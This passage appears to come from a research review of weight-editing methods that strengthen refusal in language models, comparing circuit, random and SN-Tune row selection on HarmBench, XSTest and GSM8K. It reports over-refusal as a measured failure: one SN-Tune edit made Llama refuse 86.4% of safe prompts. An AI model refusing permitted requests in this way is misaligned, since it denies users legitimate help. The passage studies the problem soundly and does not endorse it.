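Kasliwal and colleagues report these capability tests only for the unmodified models and C-Δθ, so it is unclear whether the mask helped preserve capabilities. The unmasked edit, or an edit to the lowest-scoring columns, might have preserved MMLU and GSM8K scores just as well.

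One of the AdvBench results also shows that keyword matching can undercount refusals after an edit. After the crime edit to Gemma-3-12B, refusals counted by phrase matching fell from 97.1% to 40.2%, but a Llama Guard classifier rated 100% of the replies safe. The edit had taught the model new opening phrases, many of which were presumably missing from the keyword list.

### Refusal rows against random rows

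Yu and colleagues included a random control, which C-Δθ lacks. They edited the rows in their refusal circuit, then repeated the training with the same number of randomly chosen feed-forward rows. They also tested their version of SN-Tune, and LoRA applied to all the matrices, including attention.

They trained each model once on examples of refusal and once on preference pairs, which teach it to favour a safe reply over a harmful one to the same prompt. The table averages their results over Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

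| Training data | Weights edited | Attack success, HarmBench | Safe XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.3% | 2.3% | 55.6% |
| Refusals | All matrices | 6.1% | 18.3% | 52.3% |
| Refusals | Random rows | 16.4% | 4.5% | 54.7% |
| Refusals | SN-Tune selection | 3.1% | 51.3% | 43.6% |
| Refusals | Circuit rows | 5.0% | 4.7% | 54.9% |
| Preference pairs | All matrices | 11.1% | 14.1% | 57.0% |
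| Preference pairs | Random rows | 14.9% | 4.5% | 55.0% |
| Preference pairs | Circuit rows | 2.7% | 8.8% | 54.7% |

With refusal examples, editing random rows instead of all the matrices cut over-refusal from 18.3% to 4.5%. Choosing the circuit rows did not reduce it any further. Random rows and circuit rows also gave almost equal results on GSM8K. So editing fewer weights, or leaving attention alone, seems to protect against over-refusal and lost ability, rather than knowing which rows matter.

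This weakens Yu and colleagues' explanation of their method. They suggest that ordinary training damages other abilities because changes to the refusal circuit also alter weights that those abilities need. If that were the main reason, changing random rows should have done more damage than changing circuit rows, since random selection does nothing to avoid the weights needed for maths.

Attack success was 16.4% when the edit used random rows and 5.0% when it used circuit rows. This is the best evidence in either paper that finding the units first improves an edit.

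Repeated training runs support it, though unevenly. Over four training seeds per condition, the means and standard deviations were:

| Model | Circuit rows | Random rows | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.48 ± 3.27% | 20.28 ± 6.00% | 4.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.32 ± 5.51% | 19.81 ± 3.43% | 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.35 ± 2.44% | 12.58 ± 7.00% | 1.9 |

The last column divides the difference by its standard error, estimated from the variation between seeds. With only four runs each, the result is strong for Llama, borderline for Qwen and inconclusive for Mistral. Yu and colleagues report narrower 95% intervals, which exclude zero for all three models, but those intervals come from resampling the HarmBench prompts, so they don't capture how much the results might differ with another set of training runs.

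For Llama there is further support. In a larger group of 18 runs with random rows, the best still had 11.32% attack success, while the worst run with circuit rows had 8.81%. (The main Llama run with circuit rows used a larger batch size and a hand-picked checkpoint, but the seed comparison reportedly used the same recipe for both conditions.)

Preference training on Qwen is an exception. LoRA on all the matrices, random rows and circuit rows all reached zero attack success on HarmBench and 0.19% on AdvBench, which left almost no room for a better location to help. Random rows also caused less over-refusal than circuit rows, 8.0% against 17.6%. The location may stop mattering when the training signal is strong enough for the model, much as Wang and Veitch found for truthfulness.

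SN-Tune shows that locating units badly can be worse than not locating them. On Llama it reduced attack success to zero, but the edited model refused 86.4% of XSTest's safe prompts and lost 18.8 points on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues' implementation ranks units on 200 harmful prompts and keeps those that rank highly on every one. It doesn't check how the units rank on harmless prompts, so it may well select units that matter for almost any text. It also edits attention, which makes the cause of the poor results harder to identify. The original SN-Tune might perform better than this version.

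In Llama, the circuit edit trained on refusals cut attack success from 50.3% to 5.7% on HarmBench, but only from 64.5% to 62.0% on XSTest's *unsafe* prompts, which are near-copies of its safe ones. LoRA on all the matrices lowered the XSTest figure to 50.5%. The edited Llama seems to have learned to refuse blatant requests but changed little on those near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which would also explain why its over-refusal stayed at 1.6%.

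The pattern was similar but milder in the other two models. With refusal examples, the circuit edit lowered attack success on these prompts by 14 points in Qwen and 15 in Mistral, while LoRA on all the matrices lowered it by 31 and 26. With preference pairs, the circuit edit did better than full LoRA on Llama and Mistral. Yu and colleagues don't report results for the random rows on this test, so we can't tell from it whether the choice of rows helps near the boundary.

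### Attention, input rows or output columns?

An edit guided by a search can do better than ordinary fine-tuning because it changes fewer weights, because it may change a better type of component, or because it may change better units within that type. The random-row comparison in SafeEvo separates the effect of changing fewer weights from the effect of choosing better units, at least within the feed-forward blocks. Kasliwal and colleagues masked only output projections, and Yu and colleagues masked only feed-forward rows and left attention frozen, so neither paper tests whether the type of component matters.

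No published study seems to have strengthened refusal by separately editing attention, feed-forward input rows and feed-forward output columns, with the same number of weights and the same attribution method each time. *SafeSeek* compared heads with feed-forward rows, but it switched them off instead of training them and selected sets of different sizes. For now, the evidence that output columns are the best place to edit refusal is mostly attribution scores, and high scores are a poor guide to what training can do.

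The experiment wouldn't be difficult. In Llama-3.1-8B, a limit of 1% is about 80 million weights. Each gate row, up row and output column has 4,096 weights, so the limit covers about 19,600 of them, or 76 attention heads, counting each head's own query and output matrices. A researcher would score every candidate with one method. For each type of unit, they would then separately train the top-scoring units, random units and all the units, using the same examples throughout.

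Let $R(t, s)$ be the share of harmful prompts refused after editing type $t$ with selection $s$, with the strength of each edit adjusted so that the model refuses, say, 5% of XSTest's safe prompts. Three differences then separate the three explanations:

| Explanation | Difference to measure |
|---|---|
| Fewer weights | $R(t, \text{random}) - R(t, \text{all})$ |
| Better type of component | $R(t, \text{random}) - R(t', \text{random})$ |
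| Better units within the type | $R(t, \text{top}) - R(t, \text{random})$ |

Suppose editing random output columns gave 70% and editing the top-scoring ones gave 74%, while random gate rows gave 80% and the top-scoring ones gave 81%. Choosing the top-scoring columns over random ones would then add four points, while switching from random columns to random gate rows would add ten. A study that edited only output columns would correctly report the four-point gain but miss the larger one.

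In a test of the choice of units, the random set should have the same number of units in each layer as the top-scoring set. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the units with the effect of the layers. In a comparison between types of unit, the random units should be spread over the layers in the same way for every type. Using random units here also prevents a type from doing worse just because the attribution method scores it badly.

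The number of runs also matters. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between training seeds was between 2 and 7 points. If it were 5 points, then with 16 runs per condition, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, small enough to detect a benefit of about 5 points. Each run should use a new random mask, since a single mask could be unusually good or bad.
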